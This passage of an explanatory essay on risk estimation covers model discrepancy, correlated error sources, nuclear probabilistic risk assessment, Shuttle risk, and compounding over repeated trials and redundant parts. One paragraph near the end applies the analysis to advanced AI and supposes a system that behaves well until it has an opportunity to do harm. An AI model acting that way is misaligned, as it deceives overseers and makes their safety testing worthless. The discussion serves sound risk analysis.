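In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations above the estimate with 11 observations and nearly 7 above it with 91. O'Hagan said, "With more data we become more sure of these wrong values". The one estimate close to 0.65, from 31 observations at low effort, was close by luck, since more data from the same range lead to an estimate of 0.605.

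The three ranges give different answers because friction matters more at high effort. Low-effort experiments have the smallest bias but the largest random error, since the same amount of noise is larger relative to a small output. Data from a single range give the engineer little reason to suspect a problem. Between efforts of 0.1 and 4, the best straight line stays within 0.1 units of work of the true curve, and O'Hagan remarked that it takes a lot of data to see the bend.

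Knowing the true β would not fix the engineer's predictions. At an effort of 6, the machine produces 3 units of work. The line from the middle column predicts 3.4, 13 percent too high, and the same line with the correct efficiency of 0.65 predicts 3.9, 30 percent too high. The fitted value partly compensates for the friction that the line omits, and does so best near the data.

O'Hagan's other example, an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools with it, is closer to a risk estimate because one quantity of interest is the highest temperature. The true peak is 12.2, at time 2.24. The model has roughly the right shape but the wrong law of cooling. Fitted to 91 observations up to time 1, it gave a peak of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Fitted to 91 observations up to time 4, which include the peak, it gave 11.9, which is much closer but still 4 standard deviations off. However,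 the longer record worsened the estimate of the initial heating rate, which went from 10.6 to 12.8 when the true value is 10.

An obvious repair is to add an unknown curve to account for what the model leaves out. Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed this in 2001 and called the curve the model discrepancy. The simple machine becomes *y* = β*x* + δ(*x*) + noise, and β and δ are learned together. With a flexible δ that assumed little about the curve's shape, the prediction of the machine's output at an effort of 1.5 was correct and improved with more data. At an effort of 6, beyond the range of the experiments, more data did not help. The interval for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value, but it still did not contain the true value, 0.65.

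The data alone cannot separate β from δ. An efficiency of 0.5 with one discrepancy curve fits the observations exactly as well as 0.65 with another, even if the engineer knows the true output at every effort in the range. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they added what an engineer would know about friction, namely that the discrepancy and its slope are zero at zero effort and that the discrepancy grows more negative as effort rises.

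Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, reach the same conclusion in a different way. They separate the discrepancy caused by the model's simplifications from that caused by a wrong parameter value, and prove that data can identify the parameter if the analyst sets the average of the first discrepancy in advance. When nothing is known about that average, they suggest zero. For the simple machine over efforts from 0 to 4, this default would give an efficiency of about 0.57, hardly better than ignoring friction. An engineer who knew that friction reduces the work output by 0.15 units on average over that range would get 0.65. Either way, the information that corrects the estimate comes from outside the experiments.

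Engineers still have reason to include a discrepancy term. In an example from *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026), the true parameter is 0. A fit that ignored the discrepancy gave 0.25, and one that modelled it gave −0.04, though under conditions the paper calls possibly optimistic. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends the term when the differences between the data and the fitted model follow a smooth pattern instead of scattering at random, and warns that the results depend on careful prior assumptions.

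### When averaging does help

Averaging can reduce *b* if different samples have different *b*s. Someone who wrongly believes that Brayshaw's die has faces numbered 2 to 6 will calculate an average of 4. Averaging that with the 3 from the five-faced model gives 3.5, which is exactly right because the two errors are equal and opposite. Ten thousand rolls from either model alone would not remove its error.

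In general, suppose an analyst has *K* sources, each with its own shared error, and takes *n* samples from each. If the shared errors are independent and average zero, the sources' errors cancel just as random errors do, and the variance of the overall average is τ²/*K* + σ²/(*Kn*). With the thermometers from before, the same 100 readings give very different results:

| Thermometers | Readings from each | Typical error (degrees) |
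|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.36 |

Even a million readings from one thermometer would leave a typical error of 2 degrees.

New sources usually cost more than new samples, and the formula can also be used to divide a budget between them. The best number of samples per source is σ/τ times the square root of the cost of a source divided by the cost of a sample. If a thermometer costs as much as 100 readings, the laboratory should take 15 readings from each thermometer. For the price of 1,150 readings, it could buy ten thermometers, take 15 readings from each, and reach a typical error of 0.68 degrees. Spending the same amount on one thermometer and 1,050 readings would give a typical error of 2.00 degrees.

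All this assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If the factory calibrates every thermometer against one faulty standard, the thermometers share part of their error. If that part accounts for a quarter of τ², the typical error cannot fall below 1 degree, however many thermometers the laboratory buys. The same formula applies to sources as to samples, with the correlation between the sources' errors in place of ρ.

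In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied decision makers who pay for estimates from several sources. When the errors were normally distributed and positively dependent, they found the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". Each additional source could add much less than the one before, and even an unlimited number of sources could be worth considerably less than perfect information.

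## Where systematic error enters a risk estimate

In the examples so far, each shared error came from one source and had a known size. But an estimate for a nuclear plant combines thousands of numbers, and a shared error can enter through any of them, through the equations that connect them, or through an accident the analysts left out. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call these three kinds of epistemic uncertainty parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a manual for reactor owners and NRC staff.

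The PRA in the title stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the usual way to estimate how often a reactor's core will melt. Analysts start with an event that upsets the plant, such as a broken pipe, and draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to failures of pumps, valves and people. Multiplying the event's frequency by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of one kind of accident. Adding the frequencies of the branches that end in a damaged core gives the core-damage frequency.

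A simplified plant has one emergency diesel generator. The plant loses outside power once in ten years, the generator fails 0.28 percent of the time, as in the NRC's records, and the crew fails to restore power before the fuel overheats in one case in ten. The core-damage frequency from this sequence of failures is 0.1 × 0.0028 × 0.1 = 0.000028 a year, or once in 36,000 years. Simulating 100 million years of the plant would reproduce that figure to within about 4 percent. The table shows how far off the estimate would be if the analysts had made one mistake. All the numbers except the generator failure rates are invented.

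| What is true of the plant | Kind of uncertainty | Actual frequency of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts were right about everything | | Once in 36,000 years |
| The generator is of a type that fails 2.9% of the time | Parameter | Once in 3,400 years |
| Pumps leak when the power is off, so the crew has less time and fails in half of all cases | Model | Once in 7,000 years |
| Once in 5,000 years, a flood cuts off all power and the core melts | Completeness | Once in 4,400 years |

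In each of the last three rows, the simulation underestimates the risk by a factor of five to ten, and its interval is as narrow as before.

The first full assessment of this kind was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and estimated that their probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction. The Atomic Energy Commission had begun the project, and one of its safety experts, Stephen Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

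The study drew such fierce criticism that the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but criticized much of the execution. They found errors in both directions and could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were sure only that the stated uncertainty, a factor of 5, was too small.

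### Parameter uncertainty

Parameters are the input numbers, such as failure rates and the chance that an operator makes a mistake. They are uncertain mainly because the events are rare and the records are short. The records can also be ambiguous. Drouin and colleagues point out that a maintenance log does not always show whether a faulty part would have stopped the equipment from doing its job in an accident.

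An average can also come from the wrong equipment. The 0.28 percent in the example is the NRC's figure for ordinary emergency diesel generators. For the generators that plants keep for a complete blackout, the NRC recorded 12 failures in 419 trials, or 2.9 percent. An analyst who used the first figure for blackout generators would underestimate their failure rate by a factor of about ten, even though the figure is based on 75,000 trials.

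For the Reactor Safety Study, Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Lewis and colleagues objected that reactors differ. One of the two had a device that automatically stopped certain pumps. In accidents where the reactor fails to shut down, the device cut the calculated chance of a core melt tenfold. Many other reactors did not have the device in 1975, and some still lacked it three years later.

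Analysts usually allow for parameter uncertainty by giving each input a probability distribution and drawing from it in the simulation. This widens the range of results, but only to reflect the uncertainty the analysts recognize. *Uncertainty, Sensitivity, and Bayesian Methods*, an appendix to the National Academies' report on the Aleutian Islands, describes the result of such a calculation as "a statement of the estimator's belief" about the risk. If the analyst had confidently chosen a narrow distribution around 0.28 percent, no draw would have come near 2.9 percent.

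### Model uncertainty

Sometimes there are several reasonable ways to represent part of a plant and no agreement on which is best. The leaking pumps in the table are a real example, since engineers have disagreed about how the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. According to Drouin and colleagues, analysts usually choose one approach and build it into the assessment. They may then try another to see how much the result changes. Few assessments include rival models with a weight for each.

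In the Reactor Safety Study, analysts combined rival models carelessly. A boiling water reactor shuts down by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The analysts needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in, and they knew that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, all three fail once in a million attempts. The analysts took the geometric mean of these two figures, the square root of their product, and got one in a billion.

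Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in two million, 500 times as high. The reviewers also thought the first model was so optimistic that it was useless as a bound. They preferred to calculate from an observed failure. A test had found the shutdown system inoperable in an American-designed reactor in Germany, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. This gave a failure rate of about 6 in 100,000 occasions when a shutdown system is needed, four to five times the study's estimate.

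Calculations for nearly identical plants roughly show how much modelling choices matter. Lochbaum (2000) compared several such pairs in *Failing the Grade*, a critical report for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas share one standard design, yet in their owners' assessments some events were 10 to 20 times as likely to damage the core at Callaway as at Wolf Creek. The calculated chance of an accident at Watts Bar in Tennessee was about 13 times that of its sister plant, Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was twice Sequoyah's.

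Some of these gaps may reflect real differences in risk. Apostolakis (2014) points out in *Beware of the Assumptions* that the main risks can differ even between sister units, as at the Indian Point plants in New York. But recalculating the risk at Watts Bar could not by itself have made the plant safer, so at least one of its two results was far off.

### Assumed independence

Simulation software usually treats inputs as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise, so it is easy to assume independence without noticing. In Ferson's example, described earlier, the product of *A* and *B* exceeds 14 in 6.5 percent of cases if *A* and *B* are independent, but without that assumption the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 25 percent.

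The distributions of the inputs are known. *A* has a median of 2 and typically varies by 10 percent, and *B* has a median of 5 and typically varies by 20 percent. Both are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. A product above 14 is therefore unusual, and its frequency depends on how often *A* and *B* are large together.

| How *A* and *B* are paired | Frequency of a product above 14 |
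|---|---|
| The largest *A* with the smallest *B*, and so on in reverse order | 0.03% |
| Independently | 6.5% |
| The largest *A* with the largest *B*, and so on in order | 13% |
| The worst possible pairing | about 24% |

The worst pairing matches the highest 24 percent of *A* values with the highest 24 percent of *B* values in reverse order. The largest *A* occurs with the smallest *B* in the group, and every product in the group is just large enough to pass 14. Pairing the largest values with each other produces some enormous products, but it is not the worst case because the frequency depends only on whether a product passes 14.

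Some analysts test for dependence by trying every correlation between −1 and 1. Ferson warned that this covers only a small fraction of the possible relationships. In this example, a simulation that varied the correlation in the usual way would report a maximum of 13 percent, about half the true maximum. Measuring *A* and *B* together, for instance in the same people or at the same sites, shows how they are related and so narrows the range.

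A risk estimate based on the assumption that the parts of a power plant fail independently will underestimate the chance of multiple failures if one cause, such as a flood, can disable several parts at once.

### Completeness uncertainty

A risk assessment leaves out accidents that analysts did not think of, and often some that they knew about. The NRC's list of known gaps includes sabotage, design errors, combinations of severe hazards, and "errors of commission", in which operators take a harmful action rather than fail to take a necessary one. Analysts can sometimes show that a known gap is too small to matter by calculating an upper limit on its risk. For unknown gaps, Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins.

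Because the core-damage frequency is a sum over accidents, leaving one out always makes the total too low. Parameter and model errors can make it too high or too low. But an assessment can also omit things that make a plant safer. Lewis and colleagues thought the Reactor Safety Study had exaggerated the risk by giving no credit for crews' ability to improvise, as the crew did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

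Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove their list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the risk. In the three years between publication and the review, nobody had found a new kind of accident that doubled or tripled the estimate. Some reviewers concluded that anything still missing would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was far below what experience alone could establish.

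Six months later, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Whether the study had missed this accident is still debatable. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of core melts, and the accident involved both. But Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, blame mainly the control room's poor diagnostic instruments. On their account, the study included this type of accident but did not consider the instrument problems that made it likely.

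### Reactor estimates against the accident record

Benjamin and colleagues compared the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years with the worldwide accident record. They counted three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one in 5,000, four times the estimated rate. The first two occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the estimated rate, although a count that stops soon after an accident tends to overstate the rate.

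Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years suggest that the estimate of one in 20,000 was too low, but they are too few to prove it. If the estimate were correct for every reactor in the world, there would be 0.75 accidents on average over that period, and three or more would occur about 4 percent of the time. The observed rate of one in 5,000 also falls inside the study's own range, which extends to one in 4,000.

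Benjamin and colleagues attribute the gap to incompleteness. They blame Chernobyl on errors of commission, which existing assessments did not cover, and regard only Fukushima as an accident from a known risk. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's prediction. They concede that others would also call Fukushima an underestimated risk, and there is a good case for that. Engineers knew that a tsunami could strike the plant, but its owner had prepared it for waves of about 6 metres, and the 2011 tsunami reached about 14. If a simulation capped waves at 6 metres, the plant would never flood, however many years the simulation covered.

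The industry had defended the study against the Lewis review. Science Applications, Inc. argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high and at worst just under 4 times too low. It agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13. The worldwide record since then has been about as bad as the company's worst case.

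Apostolakis raises a different objection, that records of this kind do not measure the risk of today's reactors. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that all the reactors are interchangeable. By the same method, four assassinations in 211 years would give a US president a 1.9 percent yearly risk of assassination, 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying on the job. But a president with modern protection does not face the same risk as Lincoln did. Similarly, an astronaut about to fly the sixth mission of its kind would care whether the one earlier failure came on the first flight or the fifth.

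American light-water reactors had one core-damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years, or 2.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. The average calculated frequency for 61 American units was 0.47 per 10,000, less than a fifth as high. Apostolakis attributes the difference to changes after Three Mile Island, including better operator training and stricter requirements for safety equipment. The difference may also be due to luck. Even if the calculated average had applied to every American reactor over those 3,839 reactor-years, there would have been about one chance in six of at least one accident.

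This objection is a good reason not to use the record as today's accident rate, but it is less convincing as a defence of the calculations. The changes after Three Mile Island removed causes that the accident had revealed, while the concern about completeness is about causes that are still unknown. The record is evidence of how often earlier analysts missed something, and later analysts may do so too.

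Apostolakis also holds that risk assessments "do not 'predict' the future". They organize what engineers know so that regulators can make better decisions. Much of their value does not depend on the total risk they calculate. Lewis and colleagues distrusted the study's absolute probabilities but still thought its ranking of accidents should guide the NRC's research. A systematic error that affects all accidents equally does not change that ranking. But the NRC also compares calculated frequencies with numerical guidelines, so a result that is four times too low can change its decision.

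### The Space Shuttle

The early estimates for NASA's Space Shuttle were further off. When the Shuttle began flying in 1981, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. An internal NASA study, reported by the space history website collectSPACE, later reconstructed the risk as 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, which ended with the *Challenger* disaster of January 1986.

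Over 25 flights, the chance of losing at least one shuttle would be one in 4,000 by the managers' figure, about one in five by the engineers', and more than nine in ten by the reconstruction.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) describes how NASA's analysts took their latest risk model, which included the lessons of 30 years of flights, and applied it to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. The risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights because nobody had addressed its main causes, and it fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40 percent. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam insulation, to comply with a regulator's order. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80 percent. In 2003 a piece of foam caused the loss of *Columbia*.

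Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how well an ideal assessment could have done at the time by rerunning the reconstruction without the lessons of the two accidents. Just before the 25th flight, the risk in the full reconstruction was about five times the risk in this rerun, so even a detailed assessment would have missed around 80 percent of the risk. Just before the 87th flight, the ratio was about three.

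The reconstruction is also a model, and it may be too pessimistic. Its figures imply that NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss. Benjamin and colleagues give a slightly lower risk for the first flight, 1 in 12. These differences are small compared with the managers' error of a factor of about 10,000.

Unmanned rockets fly and fail often enough that their failure rates can be compared directly with the known risks. In the same paper, the early failure rate of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets was about ten times what known risks accounted for, and that of the American Atlas was three times. The American Delta had hardly any excess, probably because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed on five of its first ten launches. Across these rockets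 and the Shuttle, the total risk halved in about 40 flights, which the paper attributes to engineers fixing each hidden cause once a failure revealed it.

### When the argument itself is flawed

For the most dangerous events there may be no failures to learn from. The estimate then rests entirely on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include that possibility. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

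P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The probability of a disaster *X* is P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*)P(¬*A*), where *A* means that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. The first term is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, times the probability that it is sound. The second is the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed, times the probability that it is flawed. An expert who reports a calculated risk reports only P(*X* | *A*).

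Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. The case where the calculation is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. The next table keeps the two assumptions about flaws and changes only the calculated risk.

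| Calculated risk | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

The possibility of a flaw in the underlying argument hardly matters when estimating ordinary risks but dominates estimates of tiny ones. For the one-in-a-billion figure to be right to within a factor of two, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about one in a million, and few arguments are that reliable.

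Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Like Ord and colleagues, it argues that for very low probabilities, the chance that the estimate is wrong far exceeds the chance of the disaster.

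A risk estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the underlying theory, in how the analyst applied it, or in the arithmetic. These flaws include more than model and parameter uncertainty, since an analyst can choose the right model and inputs and still make a mistake. The Lewis group found such a mistake in the Reactor Safety Study. To smooth out jumps between categories of radioactive release, the team had added 10 percent of the neighbouring categories' probabilities to each category. The reviewers called this step "plain wrong", although it changed the result little and made the risk look higher.

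The weak point of the formula is P(*X* | not *A*). A flaw in the argument is not evidence that the disaster will happen, and the conclusion may still be true, so this probability has to reflect what one would believe without the argument. Someone who put the chance of a collider disaster at one in a trillion on general grounds would get a total of about one in 10¹⁵. That is reassuringly small, but it is 10²⁵ times Mangano's figure. The formula shows that nobody can justify a number as small as 10⁻⁴⁰ by one calculation, but it does not show that the risk is high.

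Running a simulation more times makes P(*X* | *A*) more precise but doesn't change the chance that the argument is flawed. Adding a second argument can reduce the chance that the estimate has no sound argument behind it. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The second term then drops to one in a billion if the risk is 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed. If both arguments rest on the same mistaken theory, the second barely reduces this term.

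## When the distinction changes the answer: repeated trials and redundant parts

A valve might have a 5 percent chance of failing for either of two reasons. Each attempt to use it might have a one-in-twenty chance of failing at random, or one valve in twenty might leave the factory jammed, in which case this valve either always fails or never does. If the plant will need the valve only once, both cases call for the same precautions and justify the same betting odds. Critics of the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty conclude that the words are only labels.

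The critics are right about a valve used once. If its failure probability *p* is uncertain, the chance that it fails is the average of *p* over all the values the engineer thinks possible, however that average arose. But most risk estimates combine several chances to fail, such as sixty months of operation or two valves on one pipe, and the source of the 5 percent can then change the result by a large factor.

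### Is the distinction real?

Many engineers regard aleatory uncertainty as a feature of the world. Li and colleagues call it a property of the structure that no amount of data would remove, and say that epistemic uncertainty "belongs to the observer". Helton, Johnson and colleagues, in their work on presenting risk analysis results, also attribute aleatory uncertainty to inherent randomness in a system.

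The best evidence for physical chance comes from quantum physics. Two atoms of the same radioactive isotope are identical as far as physicists can tell, yet one may decay today and the other in a thousand years, and quantum theory gives only a probability for each. Experiments on entangled particles have also ruled out a broad class of theories in which hidden details settle the results in advance. Physicists still disagree about what this means. In the many-worlds interpretation, for example, every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe, and observers are uncertain only about which branch they are in. Even if atomic decay is a matter of chance, a valve sticking may not be, since someone who knew enough about the valve's corrosion might predict its failure.

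The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that all probability expresses somebody's ignorance. He opened the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability* with "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", a thesis he called paradoxical and a little provocative but genuine (Bayesian Spectacles, *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part I)*). He meant that probability exists only in people's minds. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, writes that few sentences in the philosophy of probability have caused more confusion. The British statistician Dennis Lindley also treated probability as personal.

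De Finetti measured a person's probability by the odds at which they would bet. By this measure, someone who will pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a valve fails assigns the failure a probability of 5 percent. Nau (2001) points out in *De Finetti was Right* that such a price can also depend on how much the bettor would value money in each outcome. A plant owner who would badly need cash if the valve failed might pay 10 cents for the same ticket without thinking failure any more likely.

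De Finetti thought the usual definitions of "objective" probability, such as a fixed but unknown frequency, were useless by themselves but good as auxiliary devices within his own theory, in a passage reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*. His representation theorem shows why they are useful. Suppose an engineer sees nothing to distinguish the valves in an endless production run, so the order in which good and bad ones appear doesn't affect the engineer's probabilities. The engineer's beliefs must then match a model in which all the valves share one unknown failure rate and each fails independently at that rate. Someone who denies that the rate exists therefore calculates the same risks as someone who believes in it.

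In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not, so the label depends on the model. The designer of a new bridge treats the strength of its concrete as aleatory, because batches vary and nobody has mixed these yet. Once the bridge is built, an inspector can test samples of the concrete, so the uncertainty about its strength becomes epistemic. Analysts can use the label to decide which uncertainties are worth reducing. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* gives another reason to separate the two types. If a model's inputs describe only chance variation, its result can be read as the share of such structures that would meet the requirement in the long run.

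Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the choice between the labels "aleatory" and "epistemic" matters because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. They say an analyst who misclassifies it may miss this dependence. If two valves share an unknown failure rate, a failure of the first is evidence that the rate is high, which makes a failure of the second more likely. Samples that share an error are correlated for the same reason.

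### Repeated trials

Suppose a new chemical plant has a 5 percent chance of a disastrous explosion in its first month. If the plant faces an independent 5 percent chance every month, the chance of an explosion within five years is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. But if the 5 percent reflects doubt about whether the design has a flaw that would destroy the plant as soon as it starts, the chance over five years is still 5 percent.

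Many real cases lie in between. In the last column of the table, the plant is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 10 percent chance of exploding each month. The chance of an explosion in the first month is again 5 percent.

| Months of operation | Fresh 5% chance each month | 5% chance of a flaw that acts at once | Either safe or 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 12 | 46% | 5% | 36% |
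| 24 | 71% | 5% | 46% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The three plants also differ in what their owners can learn from survival. If each month brings a fresh chance of explosion, a year without one is luck, and the next month is as dangerous as the first. If the danger is a flaw that would cause an explosion in the first month, surviving that month proves that the flaw is absent. In the mixed case, a year of survival lowers the probability that the plant is the dangerous type from 50 to 22 percent, and the risk in the thirteenth month to 2.2 percent. After two years, the monthly risk is 0.7 percent.

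Survival is evidence only against dangers that would probably have caused a failure by now. If the flaw matters only when the river floods, two years without a flood provide almost no evidence about whether it exists.

The same figures apply to sixty plants of one design that each run for a month. On average, three explode, whether the plants' risks are independent or come from a possible design flaw that would act at once. If the risks are independent, the number will usually be between one and five. With the possible flaw, there is a 95 percent chance that no plant explodes and a 5 percent chance that all sixty do. An insurer with enough money set aside for five explosions would be fairly safe in the first case but would have a 5 percent chance of ruin in the second.

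Li and colleagues' structure, which had a 0.27 percent chance of failure in the example near the beginning, combines a fixed strength with a changing load. If the load is the heaviest of the year, drawn anew each year, compounding 0.27 percent over 50 years gives a 12.5 percent chance of failure. But that figure would be right only if the structure's strength were also redrawn each year. A real structure has one strength, and if it does not deteriorate, its chance of failure within 50 years is only about 2 percent. Roughly half of that risk falls in the first ten years, because weak structures tend to fail early. One of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's two examples is also about reliability over time, and the other is about a system with several parts.

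People who write about the risks of advanced AI face the same choice of model. Suppose that running a certain AI system for a month has a 5 percent chance of destroying the world. If the risk is independent each month, the chance of destruction over five years is about 95 percent. If the 5 percent is instead doubt about whether the system is safe at all, the total may stay at 5 percent. Whether risk compounds depends on whether it is independent from one trial to the next, not on whether it is aleatory or epistemic. If chance events in training permanently settle whether the system's goals are safe, the risk is aleatory but does not compound. Conversely, suppose that one question in a hundred makes the system fail dangerously, and nobody knows which ones. This uncertainty is epistemic, but each new question carries a roughly independent risk, so a hundred questions have a 63 percent chance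 of including a dangerous one. Survival is also weaker evidence of safety for a system that might behave well until it has an opportunity to do harm.

The correction also applies to plants and bridges. Risk compounds fully over repeated trials when chance or circumstance settles each outcome separately, but not when the same unknown fact decides them all. Epistemic uncertainty is usually about facts that stay the same, such as a design flaw or a failure rate. The label "epistemic" is therefore a useful warning that risk may not compound fully, but it doesn't replace checking what the trials share.

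### Redundant parts

A shared unknown lowers the total risk in repeated trials, where one failure is enough for disaster, but raises it in systems with redundant parts, which protect against single failures.

Suppose a pipe has two valves of the same make and leaks only if both fail to close. The engineers do not know how reliable that make is. They think its failure probability per attempt is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1, which gives an average of 0.0505. An analyst who squares the average gets 0.0026 for the chance that both valves fail.

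The correct figure is nearly twice as high. If the make is good, both valves fail with a probability of 0.001², or 0.000001. If it is bad, the probability is 0.1², or 0.01. These average 0.0050. In general, the average of *p*² equals the square of the average of *p* plus the variance of *p*. Squaring the average leaves out the variance, which measures the engineers' uncertainty about *p*.

Following the valves in order gives the same answer. The first valve fails with probability 0.0505. If it fails, the make is bad with probability 0.99, so the second valve fails with probability 0.099, not 0.0505. The relative error from using 0.0505 for every valve grows as more valves are added.

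| Valves that must all fail | Average multiplied by itself | Correct probability | Correct figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.00013 | 0.00050 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.0000065 | 0.000050 | 7.7 |

George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan drew attention to this mistake in 1981. Nuclear engineers call the dependence behind it the state-of-knowledge correlation. The NRC explains that it arises when analysts estimate the failure rates of similar parts from the same data. Any error in the data then affects the estimates for all of those parts.

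The same mistake can occur in a Monte Carlo simulation. If the simulation draws a failure probability for each valve separately, both valves are bad in only a quarter of the runs, one is bad in half, and both are good in the remaining quarter. As the number of runs grows, the average approaches 0.0026, which is the wrong figure. According to the NRC, the correct procedure is to group all the parts whose rates come from the same data, draw one value for the group in each run, and use it for every part. If engineers have separate data on the pumps of two systems, the pumps form two groups.

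The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the shared rate is. Risk analysts often describe this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution and an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. An error factor of 10 means the analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true rate is more than ten times the median. The table shows how much the correct probability of several failures exceeds the probability obtained by multiplying averages.

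| Error factor | Two parts must fail | Three parts must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| 10 | 7.1 times | about 360 times |

More observations narrow the distribution and so weaken the correlation. If engineers have seen one type of valve fail 3 times in 700 trials, the chance that two such valves both fail is roughly 30 percent higher than the square of the average failure probability. If they had seen 200 failures in 70,000 trials, the difference would be about half a percent.

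In a whole plant, the correction is often small. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), written for EPRI, an American power-industry research institute, reports that the correction raised the core-damage frequency by less than 10 percent in several plant models. Many accidents do not involve two failures of the same type of part, and plants increasingly use their own data for their most important equipment, which splits the parts into smaller groups. EPRI's rule of thumb is that, for an error factor of 3, the total risk rises by less than 10 percent as long as accidents that need two correlated failures make up less than about 18 percent of it. For an error factor of 10, the limit is about 2 percent.

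EPRI also names a case where the correction matters. Pairs of valves separate the high-pressure water around a reactor's core from pipes that can withstand only low pressure. If both valves in a pair rupture, the low-pressure pipes may burst and let the cooling water escape. Valve ruptures are so rare that their rate is very uncertain, and the error from squaring an average rate grows with that uncertainty.

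The mistake can also remove an accident from the calculation. A plant model contains so many combinations of failures that analysts discard those with frequencies below a cutoff. The NRC warns that if they calculate the frequencies without the correlation, they may discard combinations that belong above the cutoff. With three parts and an error factor of 10, a combination could look 360 times rarer than it is. Adding the correlation to the simulation afterwards would not restore a discarded combination.

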